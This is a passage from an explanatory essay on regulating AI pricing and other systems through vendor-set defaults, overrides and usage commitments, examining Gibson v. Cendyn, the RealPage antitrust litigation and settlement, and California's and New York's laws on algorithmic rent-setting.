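# Regulating AI through vendor-imposed defaults and usage commitments

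## What defaults and usage commitments are, and where AI law can attach

A company that sells an AI system decides which features are on by default, whether the system can act before anyone approves its output, and what customers must promise about how they will use it. Settings, contract terms and instructions like these are deployment conditions, which govern how people use an AI system after a company supplies it. Legislatures and courts can act on these conditions without ruling on the underlying technology, and they have begun to do so in the United States and Europe.

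### From the model to the person affected

Few organisations now build an AI system from end to end. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains a large language model, a system that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text. The app's developer then trains it further on patient records from two unrelated hospitals. With the clinic that buys the app, the doctor who uses it and the patient whose visit it summarises, at least seven parties have a stake in one summary.

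Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide such chains into developer, deployer, user and recipient. The recipient experiences the result but has no part in producing it. Their "deployer" is a company in the middle of the chain that adapts the model for a particular purpose. In the European Union's AI Act, according to the definitions published by the European Commission, a deployer is instead a person or body using an AI system under its own authority. In the medical example, this is the clinic. The Act's meaning is more useful for discussing deployment conditions because it separates the organisation that receives the conditions from the vendor, the company that supplies the system and sets them. A vendor may have trained the model itself or built a product on someone else's.

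The model's developer controls the training and the limits that nobody downstream can lift. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company divides its published rules for model behaviour into hard rules and defaults. A user who wants the model to insult him for fun can set aside the default against abuse, but neither he nor a business building on the model can switch off the rule against helping to make a bomb. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its model Claude, and end users.

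The vendor of the finished product controls the interface, the settings and the contract. It usually writes a system prompt too, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's input. Several companies in one chain can each add their own. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each sees only its own contribution, so a company that notices its product treating one group of people worse than another cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination. The deployer decides which employees get access, what authority they have and how their managers judge them. The user decides how to respond to a particular output, within the limits the others have set, and the recipient usually controls nothing.

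The parties along this chain differ in what they know and what they can control. Developers know their models' limitations and known failures but not the eventual uses, as Reed and colleagues point out, while users know the uses but may never hear of the failures. A deployer cannot always undo what a company earlier in the chain has done, and Hopkins and colleagues note that it may have to change vendors to get the behaviour it wants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users who lacked practical control. A legal duty on a clinic to keep a feature off will achieve little if the vendor provides no way to turn it off.

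### One pricing model, sold three ways

Suppose a vendor has a model that recommends monthly prices for self-storage units. The vendor's customer, the deployer, is a storage company with forty sites, and the user manages one of them. One morning, the model outputs a price of $140 for an empty unit.

The vendor could sell the model as advice only. The figure appears in a daily report, and the manager types whatever price she thinks right into the company's price list. If she does nothing, yesterday's price stands. In a pre-filled version, $140 is already in the price field when she opens the list. She can confirm it or type over it, and yesterday's price still stands if she does nothing, but accepting $140 is now the quickest way to finish the job. In an automatic version, $140 takes effect at six in the morning unless she objects beforehand.

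All three products use the same model and make the same errors. They differ in their default setting, the option that applies unless the user changes it. In the pre-filled version, the default is a single number. The automatic version can have a second default if it arrives with automatic pricing switched on, because someone at head office then has to find the setting to turn it off. Automatic pricing is an autopilot mode, a setting in which the system's output takes effect without a person approving each instance. A vendor can offer an autopilot mode but leave it off by default.

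The manager's power to reject or change the $140 price is an override. She has one in every version, but the time and effort needed to use it vary. With automatic pricing, she must act before six. Her employer might also require a written reason, or let only regional managers use the override.

An adherence requirement is a contract term, target or incentive that makes people follow the output. The vendor might cancel the licence of any company that accepts fewer than nine in ten recommendations, or the storage company might pay a bonus to managers who rarely depart from them. Either could accompany the advice-only version. The manager would then have less freedom than under an autopilot mode that can be overridden easily and without penalty, even though the product is labelled as advice.

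A usage commitment, by contrast, restricts what the customer does with the system. The vendor might make the storage company promise never to use the model to raise prices in a declared emergency. Vendors commonly collect such restrictions in a usage policy, a published list of permitted and forbidden uses, which customers promise in their contracts to follow. OpenAI's usage policies, which cover what people may do with its products, are separate from its rules for model behaviour.

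Real products combine these elements. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered GuestRev, software that recommends hotel room prices at least once a day. According to the complaint, hotels could put GuestRev on "autopilot", which sent its prices straight into their own booking systems. Employees needed "override permissions" to depart from a recommendation. GuestRev thus had an optional autopilot mode and a restricted override, but it did not require hotels to adopt its prices. The complaint also quoted the vendor's marketing, which put the acceptance rate at 90 per cent. That figure alone does not show how much of the acceptance was due to the settings and how much to the quality of the recommendations.

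Reed and colleagues distinguish AI systems by whether a person approves the decision. Where a system only analyses and presents information, a person in theory makes the final decision, and existing regulation can hold that person's employer responsible. They accept that people may in time rubber-stamp whatever appears, and leave the employer to prevent this through training and organisation. The pre-filled version is hard to classify on this view because it is formally advice but may work much like the automatic version in practice.

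### Forbidding, requiring and enforcing

Law can forbid a deployment condition, such as an adherence requirement that competitors impose on one another. The Ninth Circuit wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" break federal antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to abide by a third party's pricing recommendations.

Law can also require a condition. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Utah, which requires chatbots in a variety of applications to identify themselves as synthetic, so a vendor there cannot leave disclosure up to the customer.

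Law can also enforce, or refuse to enforce, a condition that the vendor wrote. If the storage company breaks its promise about emergencies, the vendor may cut off its access or sue for breach of contract. A court can then enforce the promise, or decline to because the term is unclear or unlawful. The vendor, rather than a legislature, chose the content of this rule, and it can rewrite the promise next year or overlook a breach by a valuable customer. Tenants who paid the higher prices are not parties to the contract and ordinarily cannot sue to enforce it.

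A requirement can amount to a ban, and a statute's wording determines which products can still be sold. A statute requiring a manager to approve each price before it takes effect would, in practice, forbid the automatic version but allow the pre-filled one. A statute forbidding adherence requirements would allow both, but would forbid the advice-only version if it came with a bonus scheme.

### Capability rules and the case for looking elsewhere

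A capability rule is a legal duty triggered by what a model can do, or by a proxy such as the amount of computation used to train it. One example would be a duty to report any model that scores above a set threshold at finding software vulnerabilities. Such a rule treats the three storage products alike because they contain the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that regulators who look only at the model will often miss what makes a use harmful. Their clearest example is the phishing email, which lures the reader to a fraudulent page. The email may be indistinguishable from ordinary office correspondence, and the malicious content is on a page the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They reason that if the harm depends on the setting, most of the defences must too.

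Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their argument does not cover material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* gives an example of a safeguard that suits the model, since its developer can stop an agent from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than every company that builds on it could. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think rules on use can burden innovation as heavily as rules on models, and often more so, because compliance costs put customers off adopting the technology. For the most advanced systems, they would regulate the large companies that build them. Their objection on cost may carry less weight against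 a rule about one default setting, which is much narrower than the broad statutes they criticise.

Should law attach to the conditions on which vendors supply AI systems rather than to what the models can do? If so, should it forbid certain conditions, require them, or enforce the ones vendors set themselves? The answers depend partly on whether defaults change how people behave, since a rule about defaults would achieve little if they don't. The answers also depend on what older law already achieves, and the American cases draw heavily on two bodies of law that long predate AI.

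### Agreements in restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute Congress passed in 1890, outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws that the Supreme Court long ago limited this ban to unreasonable restraints. Read literally, the statute would prohibit almost any contract. Violations carry fines of up to $100 million for a corporation, or more in some cases, and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Injured private parties can sue for three times their loss.

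Everything turns on the agreement. A storage company that raises its prices entirely on its own has not broken Section 1, however high it goes. Courts sort agreements by who makes them:

- **Horizontal** agreements are between competitors. If forty storage companies promise one another to charge what the model recommends, they have fixed prices. That is illegal *per se*, meaning that a court will hear no justification and need not measure the effect on the market.
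- **Vertical** agreements run up and down a supply chain, like each storage company's licence with the software vendor. Courts judge them under the "rule of reason", looking at the business, the history of the restraint and its actual effect on competition.
- **Hub-and-spoke** conspiracies combine the two. The vendor is the hub, the licences are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors joins the spokes together.

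An agreement can be tacit, but plaintiffs need facts from which a court can infer that competitors agreed. The hotel guests in *Gibson*, who sued several Las Vegas Strip operators and GuestRev's vendor, Cendyn, could not supply such facts. The trial court dismissed their hub-and-spoke claim, and they abandoned it on appeal. They kept a second claim, that the hotels' separate licences had together pushed up room prices.

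The Ninth Circuit rejected that as well. The judges held that the software licences must themselves restrain competition for hotel rooms; it is not enough that several competitors buy the same software and prices then rise. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over about a decade. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in another's recommendations, and each hotel remained free to ignore the recommended prices. The law firm Skadden calls this the first appellate decision on algorithmic pricing software in *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

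*Gibson* ended before trial, so no court has determined how the hotels used GuestRev. But the reasoning in the case gives deployment conditions legal weight. If the licence had required hotels to follow the recommendations, the guests could have cited that requirement as a restraint. Automatic acceptance without such an obligation is a harder case, and it became central to the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents.

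### Defective design and missing warnings

Under product liability law, a business that sells a defective product is liable for harm the defect causes to people or property. The rules come mostly from state courts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary that binds a court only if the court adopts it, sorts defects into three categories. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a missing bolt in one ladder. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so it is present in every ladder the company makes. The third category is inadequate instructions or warnings.

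Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Under one version of the older consumer-expectations test, from a 1970 Nevada case, the product must have failed to perform as one would reasonably expect and have been more dangerous than an ordinary user would contemplate (CALI, *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*). Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted this test in favour of risk-utility.

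A default setting fits the risk-utility test well. The storage company might also buy an AI controller for its heaters that is set by default to restart a heater after a fault. If a heater restarts at night and burns a tenant's furniture, the tenant can propose, as the alternative design, the same controller with automatic restart switched off until someone has inspected the heater. This change costs almost nothing, which helps the tenant. The vendor can reply that a heater that stays off in January lets the pipes burst, and a jury would have to weigh the two risks.

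Failure to warn is a separate claim. The tenant would argue that reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced the danger, for instance a notice at installation that the heaters restart by themselves. A vendor that hid the setting in a menu and never mentioned it could face both claims over one fire. A tenant who only overpaid for a unit could bring neither claim, because overpaying is not an injury to person or property.

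Even if the tenant won, the vendor could keep shipping automatic restart switched on and pay damages for any resulting fires, whereas a statute could forbid the feature.

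## RealPage: automatic acceptance of recommended rents

A government antitrust case can also end in a court order that changes a product's settings. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, under the Sherman Act. The amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), added six landlords as defendants. RealPage agreed to settle with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has tried the allegations.

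The allegations differ from those in *Gibson* on the two points that had helped the hotels. The department alleged that RealPage pooled competing landlords' confidential lease records and worked hard to stop the landlords from ignoring its recommended rents.

### From lease records to a daily rent

RealPage sold three pricing products and estimated that it held at least 80 per cent of the market for such software. Its two main products were YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which shared much of YieldStar's code. Landlords used these two to price about three million apartments. With the third product, Lease Rent Options, landlords mostly entered information about competitors manually.

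Every AIRM and YieldStar client agreed to share its records, which RealPage updated nightly. The records showed the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length and status of each lease, and how many prospective tenants had visited or applied. RealPage drew similar records from landlords who used its other software, which gave it data on more than 16 million units. Public listings show asking rents for vacant apartments but not what existing tenants pay to renew.

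According to the complaint, AIRM turned these records into rents in five steps. YieldStar worked in much the same way but without the first.

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained a machine-learning model on millions of leases, applications and visits. This produced numerical weights for predicting supply and demand, which RealPage used for AIRM clients across the country.
2. For each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments such as a building's one-bedrooms, the software picked out nearby properties with similar layouts and rents. It used their signed leases to calculate a market minimum and a market maximum.
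3. Every night the software forecast vacancies and applications and checked whether leasing was on track. It recommended a new price if leasing was ahead or behind, or if competitors' rents had moved.
4. To decide how large the change should be, the software estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each possible rent. This estimate also drew on competitors' leases.
5. In the morning a property manager reviewed the recommendation and entered a price for the floor plan. The software converted that price into a rent for each apartment, start date and lease length, with adjustments for features such as a good view.

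The adjustments in the fifth step applied to whatever price the manager entered, even if it overrode the recommendation. If too many leases were due to end at the same time, the software raised the rent on new leases ending then. If a landlord switched on the "market seasonality" setting, the software also counted competitors' expiring leases. One of the largest landlords in the country used this setting at 98 per cent of its properties. The adjustment for expiring leases could only raise rents. A landlord that rejected every recommendation could therefore still charge rents that reflected its competitors' confidential data.

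RealPage also built in rules, called guardrails, that interrupted the model's ordinary calculation and tended to push rents up. The software would recommend rents above the market maximum but never below the market minimum. A rule called the governor recommended the model's calculated price when that price was expected to bring in more revenue than the day before, and otherwise recommended the recent average. When demand looked too weak to fill a building, "revenue protection" lowered the target number of leases instead of the rent. One landlord told RealPage in June 2023 that "something in your model is broken", because rents were not falling much despite many available apartments. Once a floor plan reached its target occupancy, the software recommended the highest rent among the property's competitors, even if some apartments were still empty.

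### How RealPage raised acceptance

Managers could accept all of the morning's recommendations at once, but to reject them they had to go through each floor plan separately and supply "specific business commentary" for each, even to keep the previous day's rent. RealPage told managers to cite something the model could not take into account, such as renovations in the building, rather than just a preference for another price. The refusal then went to a pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee, who could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. One client complained that the design made it hard to do anything except accept.

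Auto-accept put a recommended rent into effect without a morning decision by the landlord if the change fell within set limits, which by default were 3 per cent in a day and 8 per cent in a week. A rent of $2,000 could reach $2,160 within a week without anyone at the landlord approving the new price. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. They could also choose partial acceptance, under which a recommended rise of 5 per cent became 4 per cent if the daily limit was 4 per cent.

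The complaint quotes RealPage's internal documents on how it promoted the feature. In its guidance for setting up new clients, RealPage told staff to confirm that auto-accept was "on". Training material described building clients' trust until they would let auto-accept run with "very wide parameters", which the document equated with accepting all recommendations. RealPage trained its advisors to suggest that landlords who did not want auto-accept switch it on with limits of zero, so that it would never accept a change. The advisor then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

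Pricing advisors also took part in the daily review of rents. RealPage asked property managers to finish their review by 9:30 a.m., and an advisor put the agreed prices into effect within the hour. If a manager wanted to cut a rent when the software recommended raising it, the advisor stopped the process and went to the manager's supervisor. Landlords that bought the advisory service also agreed to quote prospective tenants only the rents the software generated, and to revise leasing agents' commissions to encourage revenue growth. Of these terms, the promise about quotes came closest to requiring adherence to the software's recommendations, but a manager could still change the floor-plan price on which the quotes depended.

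Some landlords compared their auto-accept settings with competitors'. In January 2018, a director at Willow Bridge asked her counterpart at Greystar, a rival landlord, how Greystar used auto-accept. The counterpart replied with Greystar's standard daily and weekly limits and the days on which it used the feature. A landlord with that information knows how far a rival's rents can move before a person has to approve the change.

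### How often landlords accepted

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final floor-plan price was within 1 per cent of it. By that measure, landlords nationally accepted between 40 and 50 per cent of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. This is far below the 90 per cent that GuestRev's vendor advertised to hotels, although the two companies may have counted differently.

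RealPage responds to the allegations by saying that clients remained free to refuse its recommendations, and these figures partly support that. The department acknowledged that landlords may not accept every recommendation, but argued that the acceptance rate understates the software's influence because a manager may move partway towards a recommended price without accepting it. One RealPage employee had made a similar point, preferring to measure the gap between the recommended and final prices. Nearly 60 per cent of final prices were within 2.5 per cent of the recommendation, and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent.

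Those wider bands are weaker evidence than they look. If the software usually recommended changing a rent by only a few per cent, a manager who ignored it and kept yesterday's price would often still be within 5 per cent of the recommendation. The figures also combine prices that managers chose with prices that auto-accept entered. Measuring the software's influence would require an estimate of what the same landlords would have charged without it, which economists studying algorithmic pricing try to produce.

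The department alleged that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to use the software as designed, by reviewing its recommendations daily and setting rents through it. This theory did not depend on a high acceptance rate, because the alleged unlawful agreement concerned a shared method of pricing, and a landlord could be party to it while rejecting many individual prices. Because RealPage settled, its case with the department will not produce a trial verdict on how much protection an override gives.

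### What the proposed judgment changes

The Department of Justice filed the proposed judgment on 24 November 2025 and published the text and its reasoning the following month in its second notice titled *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The judgment would last seven years, although the department could end it after four. Its rules on software features and on RealPage's dealings with clients address specific allegations in the complaint.

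| Alleged practice | Term of the proposed judgment |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept came with preset daily and weekly limits | Each customer must set its own limits, including the maximum rise or fall |
| The governor passed on rises and held back falls | Upper and lower limits must be symmetrical, at a percentage the customer chooses |
| Recommendations could exceed the market maximum but not go below the minimum | Customers must be able to let recommendations go as far below the floor as they go above the ceiling |
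| Revenue protection reduced the target number of leases | RealPage may not reduce the target, except by rounding |
| Full floor plans moved to competitors' highest rent | The recommendation may use only the property's own information |
| Refusing took longer and required a justification | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede a refusal |
| Advisors pressed clients to accept | RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, or reward its staff for securing it |

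The judgment leaves auto-accept lawful. A landlord would have to set limits before the software could accept rents automatically, but the landlord could set them wide enough to accept every recommendation. RealPage's advisors could still discuss software settings with a client, provided they relied on public data or the client's own. They could no longer earn a bonus for getting a client to accept a price or "range of prices". A court might have to decide whether that ban covers bonuses for persuading a client to widen its auto-accept limits.

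The ban on impeding refusals probably covers the one-at-a-time rejections and the appeals to a manager's superior. An exception lets landlords record in the software why they refused. The ban applies to RealPage, not to its customers' internal management. Nothing in the judgment would stop a landlord from deciding on its own to pay managers a bonus for following nine recommendations in ten.

The rules on data depend on when RealPage uses it. While the software is calculating a price for a property, which the judgment calls runtime operation, it may not use other owners' nonpublic data, with two narrow exceptions. If a property has less than two years of history and its owner has nothing comparable, the software may use records from another metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data from before 30 September 2024.

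RealPage may train models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. It may use nonpublic rents in only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved an offer. AIRM's three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. Any future model trained on nonpublic data may not distinguish even between states. The department reasoned that the alleged harm occurred in local rental markets, which tend to be smaller than states.

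The department would select a monitor, subject to court approval, to check compliance for three years at RealPage's expense. The department could extend this term by up to 18 months. The monitor could inspect the software's code and would report to the department every year. Those reports would generally stay confidential, so tenants and outside researchers could not use them to judge whether the new settings had changed anything.

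### Whether the settings or the data matter more

The law firm Reed Smith also treats the limits on data and the redesign of the software as separate parts of the settlement. The redesign's terms on the governor, the price floor, target leases and full floor plans change the rent that the software recommends. Its terms on auto-accept, refusals and rewards affect whether that recommendation becomes the rent a tenant pays.

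If the judgment contained only the terms on auto-accept, refusals and rewards, landlords could refuse more easily, but every recommendation would still use information from their rivals' leases. The adjustments to individual apartments would use that information even after a refusal. If the judgment instead contained only the data rules, auto-accept could run with very wide limits. It would then automate a price based mainly on the landlord's own records, public listings and a model trained on old leases, which is much closer to a landlord setting rents independently.

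The data rules therefore do more to prevent the harm the department alleged. The terms on the governor and the price floor are useful separately, because a rule that favours increases can push rents up whatever data the software uses.

The data rules may have required less change from RealPage than they appear to. In 2024 it had decided to let customers remove nonpublic data from rent calculations, and Common Dreams reported that the company said the settlement's terms "bless the legality" of its product changes. RealPage also stressed that it would pay no financial penalty. But an option to remove the data is weaker than a ban, since a landlord that benefits from its rivals' records has little reason to give them up.

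Critics argue that landlords can coordinate through a common pricing method even if they share no confidential data. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing", said Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute gave the example of RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20 per cent increase to every client in a market. Each client could reject the recommendation and still safely raise rents by 10 per cent, knowing that its rivals had probably received similar advice.

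The example depends on landlords trusting one another to accept the recommended increase, because any one of them could hold its rent steady and attract tenants from the others. A requirement to accept would remove much of that risk, and so would auto-accept limits that everyone knew to be wide. The judgment forbids the requirement and lets each landlord choose its own limits, which makes a recommendation a less reliable guide to what rivals will charge. The recommendation still has some use as a guide, particularly in markets where a few large landlords manage most of the apartments and talk to one another.

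The American Antitrust Institute also suspected that RealPage accepted the limits on training data because it could fill the gap with current public data, such as the rental data that the property website Zillow publishes. The complaint gives some reason to doubt that public data would be an adequate substitute. When a prospective client asked in 2021 why AIRM cost three times as much as a competing product, a RealPage employee internally cited AIRM's daily lease data. The employee added that several large landlords had refused to switch from AIRM to the competing product even when its vendor offered it free. If the nonpublic data was worth that much to landlords, losing the current records should make the software less useful for keeping rents high.

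Two of the institute's other objections concern drafting. It pointed out that landlords may still enter what they learn about competitors, and feared that RealPage could use this information both in training and at runtime. But the proposed judgment forbids RealPage to train on this information or pass it to other owners. It still leaves a gap at runtime, because a landlord in a small market could enter its rivals' plans and receive a recommendation based on them.

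The institute also found two possible readings of the term "Subject Property". Under one, RealPage could keep using every client's live data to price every other client's apartments. This would defeat the purpose of the settlement, and the department's published explanation supports the other reading, under which a recommendation may be based only on public data or the owner's own nonpublic data. RealPage has also agreed that a court may interpret the terms in light of their purpose, which is to restore competition, even where the wording is ambiguous.

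### The court, the states and the renters

A federal court may enter an antitrust settlement like this one as a judgment only after a public comment period and a finding that the settlement is in the public interest. The Department of Justice received eight comments. In its reply, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), published in May, the department stood by the terms. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the department told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem.

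The judgment was still a proposal at that point, and it is unclear whether the court has since entered it. The delay matters less because RealPage agreed to comply while the court considered the terms. RealPage had 180 days to make the changes required by most of the rules on settings and data, but the ban on requiring or rewarding acceptance applied as soon as the court approved that interim arrangement.

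The department's case against the landlords continued separately. Greystar, Cortland and LivCor had reached proposed settlements by the end of 2025. In a July 2026 filing on its settlement with Willow Bridge, the Department of Justice (2026) repeated its allegation that landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their prices by adopting its software.

Ten states had joined the federal suit, but the proposed judgment is only between RealPage and the federal government. It expressly lets states that have not settled pursue their own claims. It also leaves them free to pass stricter laws. New York, for example, bans some rent-setting software, and California prohibits coercing anyone to adopt a recommended price. RealPage has challenged the New York law in court.

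Other governments have sued landlords. The District of Columbia settled with two of them for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*), and Kentucky settled with Greystar (Law360, *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*).

Renters brought their own class action in federal court in Tennessee. The judge refused to let state attorneys general join settlement talks but said he would consider their objections (Law360, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*). In autumn 2026 he gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert quoted by Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, called the approval "not the final word necessarily" in litigation over algorithmic pricing.

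The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. In 2023 a RealPage sales representative said about 4.8 million apartments were priced with its software. Divided equally among them, the fund would come to roughly $75 per apartment, before deductions, for a period of just over seven years.

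The class includes everyone who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 at a property licensed to use any of the three pricing products. Membership does not depend on whether the landlord accepted RealPage's recommendations, so the class covers both tenants whose rent was set by auto-accept and tenants whose building manager overrode the software every day.

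## State laws on pricing software: California's coercion clause and New York's ban

The proposed federal judgment would bind only RealPage, and for at most seven years. California and New York have passed permanent laws that also apply to its competitors. California forbids anyone who uses or sells shared pricing software from coercing another business into charging the recommended price. New York forbids landlords from setting rents with software that pools information from several of them, even if the landlords are free to ignore its recommendations. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked New York from enforcing its ban against landlords.

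### What the antitrust cases left open

The hotels' freedom to reject GuestRev's prices helped them win in *Gibson*. According to Bloomberg Law, the guests wanted the Supreme Court to decide whether agreements between a shared pricing vendor and competing firms are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason. The Court declined to hear the case, so there is no nationwide ruling on that question.

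In its analysis of the state's bill, *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that federal judges had dismissed suits over pricing software where the inputs were public and the users had not agreed to be bound by the output, citing the trial court's ruling in *Gibson* and a similar New Jersey case. The committee also described a harder situation, in which competitors each give the same vendor their private data and follow its advice without agreeing to anything. A business could then help fix prices without realising it, and antitrust law would not apply because there was no conspiracy.

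Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, thinks existing antitrust law can handle pricing software. The committee quoted her suggestion that courts replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect competitors' confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, software may not either. Her comparison fits the RealPage allegations well, but it would not have helped the guests in *Gibson*, who did not allege that the software collected competitors' confidential data.

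### How California's clause works

AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It amends the Cartwright Act, California's 1907 antitrust statute, and applies to every industry. The state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight set out the new wording in a letter to gasoline companies, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025). Under section 16729(b), anyone who uses or distributes a "common pricing algorithm" breaks the law if they coerce someone else into adopting a recommended price or commercial term. The clause covers only prices or terms that the algorithm recommends for the same or similar products or services in California.

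A common pricing algorithm is "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, set, align, stabilise "or otherwise influence" a price or commercial term. Commercial terms include availability, output and level of service. The definition mentions computers and software only as examples, so a printed formula could qualify. The data can be public or private, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill's September version. A tool that a company builds and uses alone falls outside the definition.

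RealPage's software would meet this definition even after the changes in the federal judgment, because it could still use competitors' public listings. Meeting the definition would not by itself make the software unlawful. A vendor that sells a common pricing algorithm breaks section 16729(b) only if it also coerces someone.

A separate clause, section 16729(a), forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract or conspiracy that restrains trade in violation of the Cartwright Act. This adds little, since it covers only agreements that are already illegal. The California Attorney General's Office supported the bill but said price fixing was illegal under existing law, regardless of how competitors did it.

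Anyone who loses money through a violation can sue for three times the loss, even if they never dealt with the defendant directly. For example, if a wholesaler coerced a shop into raising its prices, the shop's customers could sue the wholesaler.

### Four features and the word "coerces"

AB 325 does not define "coerces", and Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, warned of the resulting uncertainty. Business groups that opposed the bill overstated the problem when they told the Senate committee that coercion "is not an antitrust concept". The committee pointed to *Kolling v. Dow Jones*, a 1982 California decision under which a supplier that coerces its distributors into a restraint can create an unlawful combination. California's model jury instructions also explain the term.

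The committee understood coercion as imposing negative consequences on someone who doesn't accept the desired price. Its examples were a financial penalty, the loss of a financial benefit, hiding a seller's listings and adjusting the algorithm to the seller's disadvantage. The committee was analysing a June 2025 draft, but the final law also uses the verb "coerce". A court need not adopt the committee's reading. Four features of the self-storage vendor's pricing software illustrate how that reading might apply.

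Suppose first that the vendor's contract requires customers to accept nine out of ten recommendations and lets the vendor cancel the licence of any customer that doesn't. This is the clearest case, because losing the licence is a negative consequence. The vendor could reply that the storage company signed without coercion. But it would then be relying on a voluntary agreement to follow its prices, which it might have to defend under section 16729(a).

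A discount is harder to classify. The vendor could charge $1,000 a month and take off $200 for customers that accept nine recommendations in ten, or charge $800 and add $200 for customers that don't, and the bills would be the same. Both arrangements could be coercive on the committee's reading, because its examples include withholding a benefit as well as imposing a penalty. The bill's sponsors also complained of incentives, such as promotions and market research, that businesses find hard to refuse. A court might still hesitate to call an ordinary discount coercion, particularly if it were small or the customer could easily switch vendors. The RealPage judgment avoids this problem by forbidding rewards for acceptance outright.

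Auto-accept that is on by default probably falls outside California's coercion clause, because a customer that can turn it off without losing anything suffers no consequence for refusing, no matter how many customers leave it on. That could change if the vendor charged a fee for turning it off.

The fourth feature is a decline button that takes much longer to use than the accept button. The delay affects only people who refuse, so it literally fits the committee's description. But a few minutes of extra work is much milder than a penalty or a cancelled licence. The argument for coercion would be stronger if each refusal also triggered a call to the manager's superior, as the Department of Justice alleged against RealPage. The clause probably would not apply if the storage company itself pressed its managers to accept, because antitrust law generally treats a company and its employees as one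 actor.

California's clause is therefore strongest against duties and penalties. RealPage allegedly relied more on auto-accept and on making refusal take extra work, the two features a court is least likely to call coercive.

### An easier start for lawsuits

AB 325's change to court procedure may matter more than its coercion clause. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint under Section 1 of the Sherman Act cannot rest on competitors' similar behavior alone, since each may have acted independently. The complaint must also include facts that suggest an agreement. Plaintiffs have to find those facts before they can demand the defendants' internal documents, which often contain the evidence of an agreement.

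Under AB 325, a plaintiff need only plausibly allege an unlawful agreement and does not have to allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". The rule covers all Cartwright Act claims, including those that don't involve software. It should have the most effect in California state courts, because federal courts normally apply federal pleading rules even to state-law claims.

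### New York's ban on the coordinating function

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in October 2025, and it took effect that December. Multifamily Dive (2026) described it as the first statewide ban of its kind. The law applies only to residential rents. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), adds a section 340-b built on the term "coordinating function". Software performs this function if it does all of the following:

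- It collects past or current prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords that are not under common ownership or management.
- It analyses that information by computer, which includes using it to train an algorithm.
- It recommends rents, renewal terms, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

The law exempts products that calculate rent or income limits under rent regulation and affordable housing programmes.

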